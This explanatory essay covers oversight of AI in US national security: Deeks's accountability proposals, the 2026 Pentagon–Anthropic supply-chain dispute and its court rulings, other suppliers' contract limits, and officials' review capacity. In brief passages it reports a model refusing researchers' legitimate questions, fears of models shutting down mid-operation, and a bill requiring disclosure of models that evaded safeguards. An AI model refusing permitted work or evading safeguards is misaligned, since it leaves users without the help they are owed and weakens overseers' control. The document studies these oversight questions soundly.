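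Accountability is already difficult when an American drone kills civilians, because outsiders often cannot tell whether the CIA or the Pentagon launched it. AI also spreads responsibility among suppliers and users, and Deeks calls the combination "double unaccountability". She notes that Volvo promised to accept responsibility for accidents involving its self-driving cars, but few others have. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, does not apply to contractors.

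The University of Virginia School of Law uses the 2019 American raid in which Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, killed himself as its example for justification. The government planned the raid in the highest secrecy, and the public learned an unusual amount about it afterwards. Deeks's *Secret Reason-Giving* (2019) argues that having to give public reasons can improve decisions and deter abuse, and examines what happens when the government cannot publish its reasons. If a model had located Baghdadi's compound, staff could have told the president the model's confidence level and past accuracy, but perhaps not why it selected that compound.

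### From lawyers to engineers

Courts seldom hear about secret operations, so agency lawyers are largely responsible for keeping them legal. Deeks argues that AI shifts some of the lawyers' influence to engineers, who build values into a system when they decide which outcomes it should favour. Lawyers who get involved after an agency has bought the system can only try to fix problems already built into it.

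An experiment by Lisa Shay of West Point and colleagues shows how many legal decisions an engineer can end up making. They gave 52 programmers real driving data and asked them to write software to detect speeding. One group had to follow the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third a detailed specification. The three groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets to the same drivers. The programmers had to decide whether three seconds over the limit deserved a ticket, whether two offences a few miles apart were really one, and whether the weather mattered. The law of war is much less exact than a speed limit, which is about as exact as law gets. It forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

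Rozenshtein suggested, more hopefully, that with enough good data engineers might train a model to follow the law of war better than a tired or angry soldier does, and improve it further after each mistake. Deeks thought the argument reasonable and the aim good, but doubted that anyone could yet be confident of the result. She thought it might be easier to trust such systems in places without civilians.

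In practice, the approval a senior official gets from a lawyer covers less than it used to. Deeks also expects the Pentagon and the CIA to gain influence over the State and Justice Departments, which have been slower to adopt AI and may struggle to argue with agencies that understand it better. She calls this a hypothesis and says she has no direct evidence for it.

### People who check secrets for the public

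Deeks calls the people and bodies who check secret activity on the public's behalf "secrecy surrogates". The traditional ones are congressional committees, federal courts, and leakers and whistleblowers. But committees often lack the incentive or experience to challenge the executive, judges defer to it, leakers usually break the law, and whistleblowers often suffer retaliation even though the law forbids it.

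She adds technology companies, state and local governments, and foreign allies. They often know things that Congress does not, and the executive needs their help. They can also object without telling the public anything. An ally that doubts an American assessment can demand better evidence, and a company that thinks an order is unlawful can go to court. In joint operations, allied officers may have to follow stricter laws than their American colleagues and can refuse to take part.

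She wants to make secrets shallower, in the sense used by the law professor David Pozen. In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen calls a secret deep when a small group of similar officials conceals even the fact that it is concealing something, and shallow when outsiders know that the government is withholding something, even if they do not know the details. A secret AI programme that an ally, a judge and a committee all know about may stay secret, but its managers will have to defend it to people with different interests.

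Deeks admits that her surrogates have their own agendas, have incomplete information and might leak. They can also check the executive only while it needs them. In 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to accept the "all lawful uses" standard without exceptions. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, calls this step unprecedented against an American firm. A supplier has little leverage if its rivals will accept the terms it refuses, as Anthropic's did.

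### What Deeks proposes

Deeks does not expect any single reform to be enough. Many of her proposals would not need a new law.

| Who | What Deeks wants | New law needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | A statute on high-risk uses, with presidential approval and notice to Congress; regular reports; a ban on AI in nuclear command and control | Yes |
| Congress | A joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff | No, if both chambers pass a resolution |
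| Courts | Judges who ask the government to explain evidence that comes from AI | No |
| Executive lawyers | Legal advice before an agency builds or buys a system; a review of high-risk tools by several agencies | No |
| Inspectors general | Continued checks on secret programmes, including their AI | No |
| New expert board | Independent review inside the executive, with access to secrets | Yes, if the president is not to be able to abolish it |
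| Whistleblowers | Reports of abuse, including from staff of AI companies | Only for new legal protections |
| Companies | Challenges to weak intelligence or unlawful requests | No |
| Allies | Questions about how American systems work, and pressure where the United States needs their help | No |

The statute would follow the law on covert action, under which the president must personally approve each operation and tell Congress. Deeks would apply the same requirements to AI that could kill people or lead to their detention, and to cyber tools that might start a conflict by accident. The president would act on advice from several agencies and their lawyers. This would stop officials from claiming that nobody senior had known, but it would also add to the president's already heavy workload.

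A president could create the review by several agencies by signing an order. Deeks's summary of her argument in Just Security, *The Double Black Box*, suggests copying the procedures that Presidents Obama and Biden used for targeted killings. But a later president can abolish such a process just as easily, as Trump abolished NSM-25. NSM-25's companion framework had called for evaluations by an "independent reviewing authority" and for whistleblower mechanisms, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*. EPIC points out that NSPM-11 has no equivalent provisions. Tech Policy Press found the testing standards in Congress's annual defence bill "threadbare" compared with the framework.

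Deeks expects little from the courts. Still, a judge doesn't need technical training to ask why a model's output amounts to probable cause, and agencies that expect the question may choose models they can explain. She is more hopeful about quiet agreements among allies than about treaties. In *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation*, Deeks (2023) predicts that small groups of like-minded states will develop AI in line with their own values, without rules that bind all states.

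### Whistleblowers

A leaker gives secrets to the public, usually through a journalist, whereas a whistleblower follows a legal procedure that normally begins with the agency's inspector general and may end with Congress. Congress created the modern inspectors general in 1978, partly to keep itself and agency heads informed about problems in the agencies, as Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman explain in *Independent and Effective Inspectors General* (2026).

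The best-known success came in 2019, when a government employee complained about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. Officials had moved the transcript of the call to a highly classified computer system. The intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, shared the complaint with Congress, which held impeachment hearings. Deeks counts this as a success but stresses that the process seldom works as intended. Trump fired Atkinson the following April, as War on the Rocks' *An Attack on Inspector General Signals Something Much Bigger* recounts.

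Potential whistleblowers may also now doubt the independence of the inspector general's office. A February letter from Whistleblower Aid (2026), which represents whistleblowers, cites a Washington Post report that an adviser in a senior role there answered to the director of national intelligence. The inspector general is supposed to be able to investigate that director.

Another obstacle is that intelligence employees may have to wait for instructions on how to contact Congress securely. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a clause that would require inspectors general to give these instructions within seven days.

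Whistleblowers may be more useful for AI than Deeks's remark about leaked algorithms suggests. An analyst who sees colleagues approving names without reading the messages behind them can report it in a sentence, without understanding neural networks. Engineers at the supplier are more likely to notice a fault in the model, but may not know what the government uses it for. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, was the first serious attempt in Congress to protect whistleblowers in the AI industry, according to Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try*. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons later proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the defence bill. Even with these protections, an engineer who found a fault through classified work would have to report the details through secure channels.

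### Criticism from people who share the aim

Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal think tank that campaigns for civil liberties, agrees about the problem but doubts some of the proposed solutions. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) argues that the laws Deeks wants to copy were written for separate, identifiable actions, such as a covert operation or a deployment of troops. An AI system that supports battlefield command, however, may run all day and produce thousands of outputs. Congress would have to decide which outputs it wanted to hear about, and might lack the staff to understand the reports.

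Presidential approval partly avoids this difficulty because it would apply to a high-risk use as a whole rather than to each output. But a use can change after approval, when the supplier updates the model or a unit applies it to a new kind of target. The statute would have to specify which changes require new approval, much as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does.

Patel also thinks companies are unlikely to restrain agencies that they are urging to buy more AI. Deeks has moved towards this view. She told an audience in September 2025 that companies had lost interest in ethics since she began writing, and that she had become more pessimistic about them, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*.

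Patel puts more weight on public disclosure and on stronger offices inside government. She wants agencies to publish unclassified summaries of their AI inventories, and Congress to set minimum staffing for privacy and civil liberties offices and let those offices report to it directly. She also suggests separating the chief AI officers' two jobs, promoting AI and making sure it is safe. Some of these ideas relied on NSM-25 and now need a new legal basis.

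At the same Virginia panel, the law professor Martin Lederman asked whether accurate AI would differ in kind from the secret methods that agencies already use. Agencies have always relied on informants whose motives they could not fully know, and judged those informants partly by their records. Reviewers could judge a model by its record too, if the agency kept one. Lederman also argued that executive lawyers can no longer act as a check, because intelligence staff who do not tell President Trump what he wants to hear risk dismissal. This is a serious problem for Deeks, since several of the proposals that need no new law depend on those lawyers.

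Another panellist, Asaf Lubin, expected AI that outperforms people at most tasks to arrive soon and overturn current assumptions about governance. Deeks had assumed in the book that such AI was not imminent. She told Rozenshtein that it would make the double black box problem worse, but that allies, Congress and corporate whistleblowers would still have a role.

Congress may not want to act. Rozenshtein suggested that competition with China has become almost the only cause that unites Washington, and that few legislators would slow down military AI because of an occasional mistake. Deeks conceded he might be right, and pointed to allies who might be more cautious. Handrinos (2026) reports in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* that by March 2026 Deeks was predicting only small steps by Congress unless a major crisis forced larger ones.

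### Leaks, delay and lack of skill

Officials who resist outside review usually argue that it would let secrets out. Every additional person with access is a risk, which Deeks does not deny. But whistleblowers who trust the official channel have less reason to call a journalist. The government can also reveal more than it tends to assume. Patel notes that Congress required the government to review important opinions of the surveillance court for declassification, and the redacted versions have shown the public how some surveillance programmes work.

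Delay can be dangerous in an emergency. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would let its AI help stop hypersonic missiles headed for the United States. People familiar with the administration say Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with the company during the attack. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view dispute this and say the company had made an offer covering missile defence.

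Reviewers can examine a missile defence system before the military switches it on and study its record afterwards, even though nobody could sensibly ask for permission while a missile was in the air. Deeks agrees that cyber defence will need to react faster than people can, but also warns that two automated systems could escalate a clash into a war before anyone had decided to fight. Review before deployment matters more in such cases because nobody will have time to intervene later. Most military AI, including systems that translate and analyse intelligence, does not have to work in seconds.

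Many judges and legislators know little about AI, but the same is true of many officials who use it. Staff of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created, interviewed officials at various levels who freely admitted that they did not understand basic concepts. A joint committee with its own experts would help, and allies and companies already have some experts.

Rozenshtein raised a harder version of this objection, that even expert reviewers may get past the secrecy around an AI system without being able to see how it reaches its decisions. Deeks answered that they probably cannot see this directly, but that officials who expect Congress to ask why a system chose a target have a reason to demand systems that provide some explanation. Congress can also withhold money until a system is accurate enough. Deeks gave the hypothetical example of a tool that finds a hidden missile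 site but twice causes the bombing of a village. Legislators could decide that it was not ready without understanding its neural network.

### What reviewers would have to achieve

Independent reviewers need access to the programmes that matter, including those whose existence the government denies, and the executive controls much of that access. Reviewers must also be able to understand what the agency hands over. This depends more on having test results, records of errors and logs of how staff used a model's output than on reading the model's internal settings. A security clearance does not help a reviewer if the agency never kept these records.

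Reviewers must also be able to change what officials do. *Protecting Rights from Within* explains that inspectors general cannot order an agency to discipline anyone, but can establish who was responsible, recommend punishment and report suspected crimes to the attorney general. Publicity usually puts some pressure on agencies to follow such recommendations, but secret programmes often cannot be publicised. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI proposes a much stronger check, in which Congress would forbid AI in certain high-risk areas of government until the president obtained congressional approval. The most convincing evidence that existing reviewers have this power would be a case in which officials changed or stopped a secret AI deployment because a reviewer objected.

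## The view that limits must be fixed before use

A reviewer can object only to a deployment that someone has disclosed, and the objection often comes after the harm. Other critics want to settle the most dangerous questions before a system is used. They argue that if a secretary or minister cannot follow each deployment, a statute, a contract or the system's design should prohibit some uses and set conditions on others.

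In 1962, for example, President Kennedy ordered locks called permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe. They prevent a weapon from detonating until its crew enters a code that their superiors hold. A crew without the code could not use the weapon, so no president had to watch the crews. AI developers have similar but less reliable tools. They can train a model to refuse a task, filter the requests it receives, or keep it off the computers inside a drone.

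Rumsfeld's rule about strikes likely to kill more than 30 civilians was also a limit fixed in advance, and people who trust the chain of command do not object to it. They disagree with supporters of this view about who may change such limits. Rumsfeld could have raised his threshold with a phone call, but a secretary of defense cannot amend a statute and needs the supplier's consent to amend a contract.

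Limits fixed before use save time, because one decision to ban a use replaces the thousands needed to supervise it. They also matter more where complaints are unlikely. People whom an agency secretly tracks usually never find out, so no tribunal hears their case.

### Anthropic's two limits

The main test of this idea was a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in 2024, and in 2025 received Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms were looser than the commercial ones and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they always forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

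The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public history of the dispute. Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had not treated these two limits as a security risk. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then an agreement worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses for three months.

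Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. But he argued that frontier AI was not yet reliable enough to power them, and he offered to help the Pentagon make it more reliable. On surveillance, he pointed to the law, which lets the government buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Combining these scattered records into a detailed picture of someone's life once took thousands of clerks, and the expense protected people even where the law did not, but AI can now do this work for anyone's records.

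The Pentagon mainly objected to a company deciding how the military could use AI. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, quoted in Common Dreams, called "all lawful purposes" a "simple, commonsense request" and said no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its concerns were understandable, but that no supplier would have a veto over the department. The Pentagon also told OpenAI that it considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, so by its argument Anthropic's second limit was unnecessary.

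Officials also feared that Claude might fail them during an operation. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) uses press reports in the court record to identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had then told the Pentagon Anthropic had no objection.

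Michael made a more damaging claim about a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to either limit. Anthropic denies ever wanting a part in operational decisions and says its limits concern only "high-level usage areas". If Michael's account is right, the limits were not fixed before use, because Anthropic could lift them by phone. The company would also have had the role in operations that the Pentagon feared.

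### From ultimatum to blacklist

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly that the threats were contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on either limit.

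More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The formal papers, dated 3 March, relied on two statutes. On 4 March Michael was still emailing Amodei about a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

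Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing. The statute in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that it did not apply to a company that had openly stated its terms. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

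The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under this act by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but found the prospect of models "shutting down unexpectedly" in important military operations deeply sobering, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

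Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being named a national security threat. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

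The majority's evidence was fairly thin. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after deployment. The court thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. Still, Katsas identified a real difficulty. Whoever trains a model influences what it will refuse, and the Pentagon's tests before deployment cannot cover every request a commander might make.

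On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

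Lin's injunction still blocks the broader designation, but the Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of its own contracts (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and complained that its terms forbade weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In RedState's account of the appeal, however, Anthropic had allowed such work. Two weeks later Anthropic joined five other companies at a White House meeting on a voluntary AI accord, whose signatories are to hire external auditors of model safety by the end of December (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

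### What other suppliers agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified networks on the day Anthropic's deadline expired, and published part of the text in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It accepted "all lawful purposes" but says it kept three limits, which bar its technology from carrying out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. The Pentagon announced in May 2026 that eight companies, including Google, had agreed to "lawful operational use", and the announcement lists no exceptions.

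| | Anthropic, before March 2026 | OpenAI, February and March 2026 | Google, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Lethal autonomous warfare; mass surveillance of Americans | Deliberate domestic surveillance; directing weapons or taking high-stakes decisions where existing rules require a human | None in the Pentagon's announcement |
| Who can check | The Pentagon; Anthropic could not see its prompts | OpenAI's filters and security-cleared staff, according to OpenAI | Not stated |
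| Can the supplier stop a use? | Not once the model was deployed | It can run filters, and end the contract after a breach, according to OpenAI | Not stated |

OpenAI's clause on weapons forbids less than the company's summary suggests. It applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require human control of each shot. The system's design may restrict more than the clause does. OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones, so jamming a drone's connection would also cut off the model. But a model in a data centre could still rank targets for people to approve.

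The surveillance clause improved within days. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI announced a ban on deliberate tracking, including with data bought from commercial brokers, the gap Amodei had pointed out. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services. The ban covers only intentional surveillance, so a dispute could still arise over Americans whose messages an analyst collected while looking for someone else.

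OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen the contract's limits. The published text gives a date for the weapons directive but not for the surveillance rules it cites. Trump has since ordered a new version of the weapons directive, and the two sides may disagree about which version applies.

OpenAI's approach is distinguished more by its technical checks than by its wording. The company says it can verify compliance itself because it runs the filters and can update them, while its security-cleared engineers work alongside the government. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a leaked internal post, for which he later apologised. Outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI can verify compliance, because it has not shown how much of a classified conversation its filters and staff can see. The filters also raise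 a legal problem, because if training a model to refuse tasks is manipulation, blocking its answers may be too. OpenAI's main protection is that the Pentagon agreed to the arrangement.

### The bar on switching systems off

Trump's memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, limits what a supplier can do about a breach. Once a system is in service, its supplier must not be able to shut it down, weaken it or significantly change it without the government's knowledge and consent. Nguyen describes this as a ban on "kill switches", punishable by loss of contracts.

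If a supplier learns that an agency is using its model to track American protesters in breach of their contract, the supplier may complain, sue or refuse to renew. But blocking the agency's requests or withdrawing the model may count as disabling a fielded system without approval. In that case, OpenAI would find it hard to quickly use its right to end its contract after a breach. A new filter that stopped a use the agency relied on might count as a significant change.

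People who want limits in advance can accept much of this. A commander should not discover in the middle of a battle that a supplier has changed its mind, and a limit that depends on shutting a system down at that point comes too late anyway. The memorandum does not forbid agencies to agree to restrictions before a system goes into service. But agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, so a supplier would take some risk in asking for restrictions.

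Nguyen separates two questions that were mixed together in the dispute: who controls a system after deployment, and what the government may lawfully do with it. On the first, the memorandum gives control to the government. On the second, it forbids unlawful domestic surveillance and sends the weapons rules back to the Pentagon for revision, but leaves open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should decide the limits of lawful use.

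### Asking Congress to draw the line

Nguyen wants Congress to use the defence and intelligence bills for 2027 to turn the memorandum's main elements into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the revised weapons rules once they exist. He would also add money for independent evaluation. A statute would give the public a guarantee that outlasts one president, and companies would not have to negotiate for the public's rights in sales contracts.

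The memorandum's ban covers only "unlawful" surveillance. Amodei objected to surveillance that current law allows, so a statute that repeated the ban would not address his concern. Congress would have to say whether an agency may buy location records and have a model search them for patterns.

Most of the proposals that reached Congress in 2026, such as Grassley and Coons's whistleblower amendment to the defence bill, would inform overseers rather than forbid a use. Deeks's proposed ban on AI in nuclear command and control is closer to a true limit, but it comes from a book rather than a bill. OpenAI said in July that it supported legislation on the highest-risk military uses. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still raised the question of which uses it meant. By early December there was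 no public report that Congress had enacted any of these measures.

A bill by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, attaches conditions to suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes its terms. The secretary of defense would have 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more. Each company would have to:

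- disclose its security measures, who has access to its model's weights (its numerical settings), and any past cases in which the model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting;
- certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate and complete;
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovery;
- report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of finding that the issue is material.

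Banks and Gillibrand had introduced the bill by 8 October 2026, and by early December there was no report that either chamber had passed it. It would give the secretary regular information that someone outside the department must certify, which the chain of command now lacks. But the company decides when a fault is "material", and so when the seven days begin. The bill is aimed at theft, sabotage and faulty models, so the supplier would have nothing to report if the Pentagon used a sound and secure model to watch Americans.

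### Unelected companies, ageing statutes and hidden uses

Hegseth's main objection to limits in contracts was that the president and the American people should control the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to Trump, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a supplier that takes the contract but keeps control over lawful uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what they have bought.

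Anthropic answered that the Pentagon could buy elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. A seller that refuses certain terms does not govern anybody. This argument was weaker in February 2026, when Anthropic was the only company with models on classified networks and a refusal came closer to a veto. The argument became much stronger after the Pentagon signed up eight other companies. But that competition makes contracts a poor protection for the public, because an agency that dislikes one company's limits can go to a rival that has none. A statute would bind every supplier and agency, and voters could remove the people who wrote it.

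Statutes, however, become outdated as technology changes. When Congress regulated intelligence wiretaps in 1978, it distinguished between wire and radio in ways that made sense for the telephones of the day. Thirty years later, messages between foreigners abroad were passing through cables in the United States, and Congress had to rewrite the law. Statutory limits on AI could become outdated sooner, because AI changes faster than telephones did.

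One reply is that Congress can forbid an effect rather than a technology. Governments agreed in 1995 to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, and the rule has not needed a new definition of a laser. Congress can also make a limit conditional. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that current models are unreliable, so a statute could forbid them until a model passed a specified test, which Congress could revisit in its annual defence bill. Better drafting would not resolve a different problem raised by Horowitz, who sees growing concern that parts of the Trump administration might not feel bound by the rules Congress sets.

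The hardest objection to this view is that outsiders may be unable to check whether the limits are followed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, enforce its policy technically, or alter or shut down a deployed model. A supplier in that position relies on its customer to report the customer's own breach. The finding is hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's view that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contract through training.

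A hidden limit can still affect behaviour. Government lawyers read contracts and statutes before they approve a project, and most officials do not want to sign something that plainly breaks one. A clear ban also helps whistleblowers. An analyst does not need to know whether a model is 80 or 90% accurate to recognise that colleagues are searching Americans' location records. But the analyst has much less to report if the ban depends on a vague term such as "appropriate" or "unconstrained".

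Even when limits are fixed before use, someone with access must check that they are followed. Claude Gov's monitor recorded a risk score for each prompt, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores. An inspector general with the right clearances could have examined the scores without involving the company in operations. A contract or statute could require such records for every model on a classified network and specify who must read them.

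## How much one senior official can take in

Senior officials have little time to read such records. People who trust the chain of command and supporters of limits fixed before use usually don't quantify how much attention an official can give, but there is enough evidence to estimate it roughly.

### Briefings on every programme

For the Washington Post investigation *Top Secret America*, Priest and Arkin (2010) interviewed two of the Pentagon's "Super Users", the handful of senior officials with access to all its secret programmes. One said, "I'm not going to live long enough to be briefed on everything". The other said that at his first briefing he was not allowed to take notes, and that programme after programme flashed up on a screen until he yelled "Stop!" because he wasn't remembering any of it.

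The Pentagon's list of code names for its special access programmes (SAPs) ran to 300 pages. The intelligence agencies had hundreds more programmes, with thousands of sub-programmes. James Clapper, then the Pentagon's intelligence chief, said that only God had "visibility on all SAPs".

Two of the most senior officials disagreed that the system had outgrown its leaders. Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, admitted that it was a challenge to grasp the whole system, but did not think it was too big to manage. Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence until that May, said he could see "all the important intelligence programs". Both men were defending organisations they had run, while the Super Users spoke anonymously and so could be frank at less risk. Blair's claim also covers only the "important" programmes, and his subordinates presumably helped to decide which those were.

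The briefing in the dark room was also badly designed, and a written summary with time to read it would have helped. In other cases more time would have made no difference. One officer had to sign a document forbidding him to tell his own four-star commander about a programme, though the two worked together every day. When another senior official asked about a programme in his own budget, a colleague refused to tell him anything.

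Priest and Arkin's account of a failed bombing suggests that an official's most valuable work may take little time. On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit, but a passenger stopped him. American agencies already had several clues about Abdulmutallab, including a warning from his father, but these reached the National Counterterrorism Center among some 5,000 other items a day. Blair told Congress that he had not made clear who was primarily responsible for following up such leads. He could have corrected that without reading any of the 5,000 items. This supports the chain-of-command view, although Blair discovered the gap only after the attempted bombing.

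These interviews took place long before frontier AI and were about programmes. One programme may now contain several AI deployments, so a complete briefing would probably take longer today.

### Nine warrants a day

British surveillance warrants give a rough measure of one official's workload, because a minister must approve each one personally. According to the Independent Surveillance Review, which the Royal United Services Institute published in 2015, Theresa May authorised 2,345 warrants as home secretary in 2014, including renewals, for intercepting communications and interfering with property. That is about nine for each working day. Assuming ten minutes for each, May would have spent an hour and a half a day on them, or some 390 hours a year. At three minutes each, she would have needed less than half an hour a day.

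May said in a 2014 speech that warrants took up more of her time than anything else. She was more cautious that October, when she told the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament that most cabinet ministers spend most of their time on the red box, the case of official papers they work through each day. But she called the daily time she gave to warrants "significant" (*Privacy and Security Inquiry, Public Evidence Session 7*, 2014).

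May could decide so many applications because other people had prepared them. Staff and lawyers at the agency checked each one, and a senior official signed it on behalf of the agency's head. A team of about 15 people at the Home Office then checked it again and could send it back. Every application had to show that the intrusion was proportionate and had a lawful purpose, and that the agency could not reasonably get the information another way. The applications therefore covered the same questions in the same order, which made them much easier to absorb than a series of unrelated secret programmes.

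She told the committee that the number of warrants she refused was "very, very small", though she sometimes questioned whether a warrant was proportionate or asked for more information. A low refusal rate could mean that officials had already removed the weak applications, or that the minister signed whatever they gave her. Figures on how often her questions led an agency to change its plans would help to show which, but none are public.

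The latest figures are in the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024* from IPCO, the office that oversees these powers. Ministers and other authorised officials issued 3,058 targeted interception warrants in 2024, compared with 2,795 in 2014 and a peak of 4,574 in between. They also issued 3,028 targeted warrants for equipment interference (hacking), of which 565 were urgent. Several ministers share the work and police chiefs issue some of the hacking warrants, so these totals cannot be used to update May's figure of nine a day. If one minister signed every interception warrant, they would face about 12 each working day.

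The most intrusive warrants now need a judge's approval after the minister's. In 2024 the judges refused 13 applications across all powers and asked for clarification in 93 other cases. Most of those applicants then supplied enough information or revised the application. These figures are some evidence that IPCO's judges do more than sign, and there is no similar evidence for May.

This record shows that a busy minister can take a couple of thousand well-prepared decisions a year, but not that a minister could supervise as many AI deployments. A warrant usually identifies a target and a purpose and expires within months. The minister decides whether the intrusion is justified, and does not have to check whether the software that later searches the intercepted messages is accurate. May told the committee that she learned about new capabilities through a separate process, in which she could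 also ask questions. An AI model that analysts used in hundreds of investigations would probably go through that process, and the public knows much less about how much time ministers spend on it.

### What counts as one decision

Suppose an agency head is responsible for 300 AI projects, the number the CIA tested in one year, and gives each project two half-hour reviews a year. The reviews would take 300 hours, or about six hours a week over 50 working weeks. That is a lot for someone who also has to manage staff, budgets and crises, but it is possible. The workload would be very different if the agency head reviewed something other than projects.

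| What the agency head reviews | Assumption | Half-hour reviews a year | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 300 projects, each reviewed twice | 600 | 6 |
| Model updates | Four updates a year in each project | 1,200 | 12 |
| Uses | Five uses in each project, each reviewed twice | 3,000 | 30 |
| Categories of risk | Ten categories, each reviewed twice | 20 | 0.2 |

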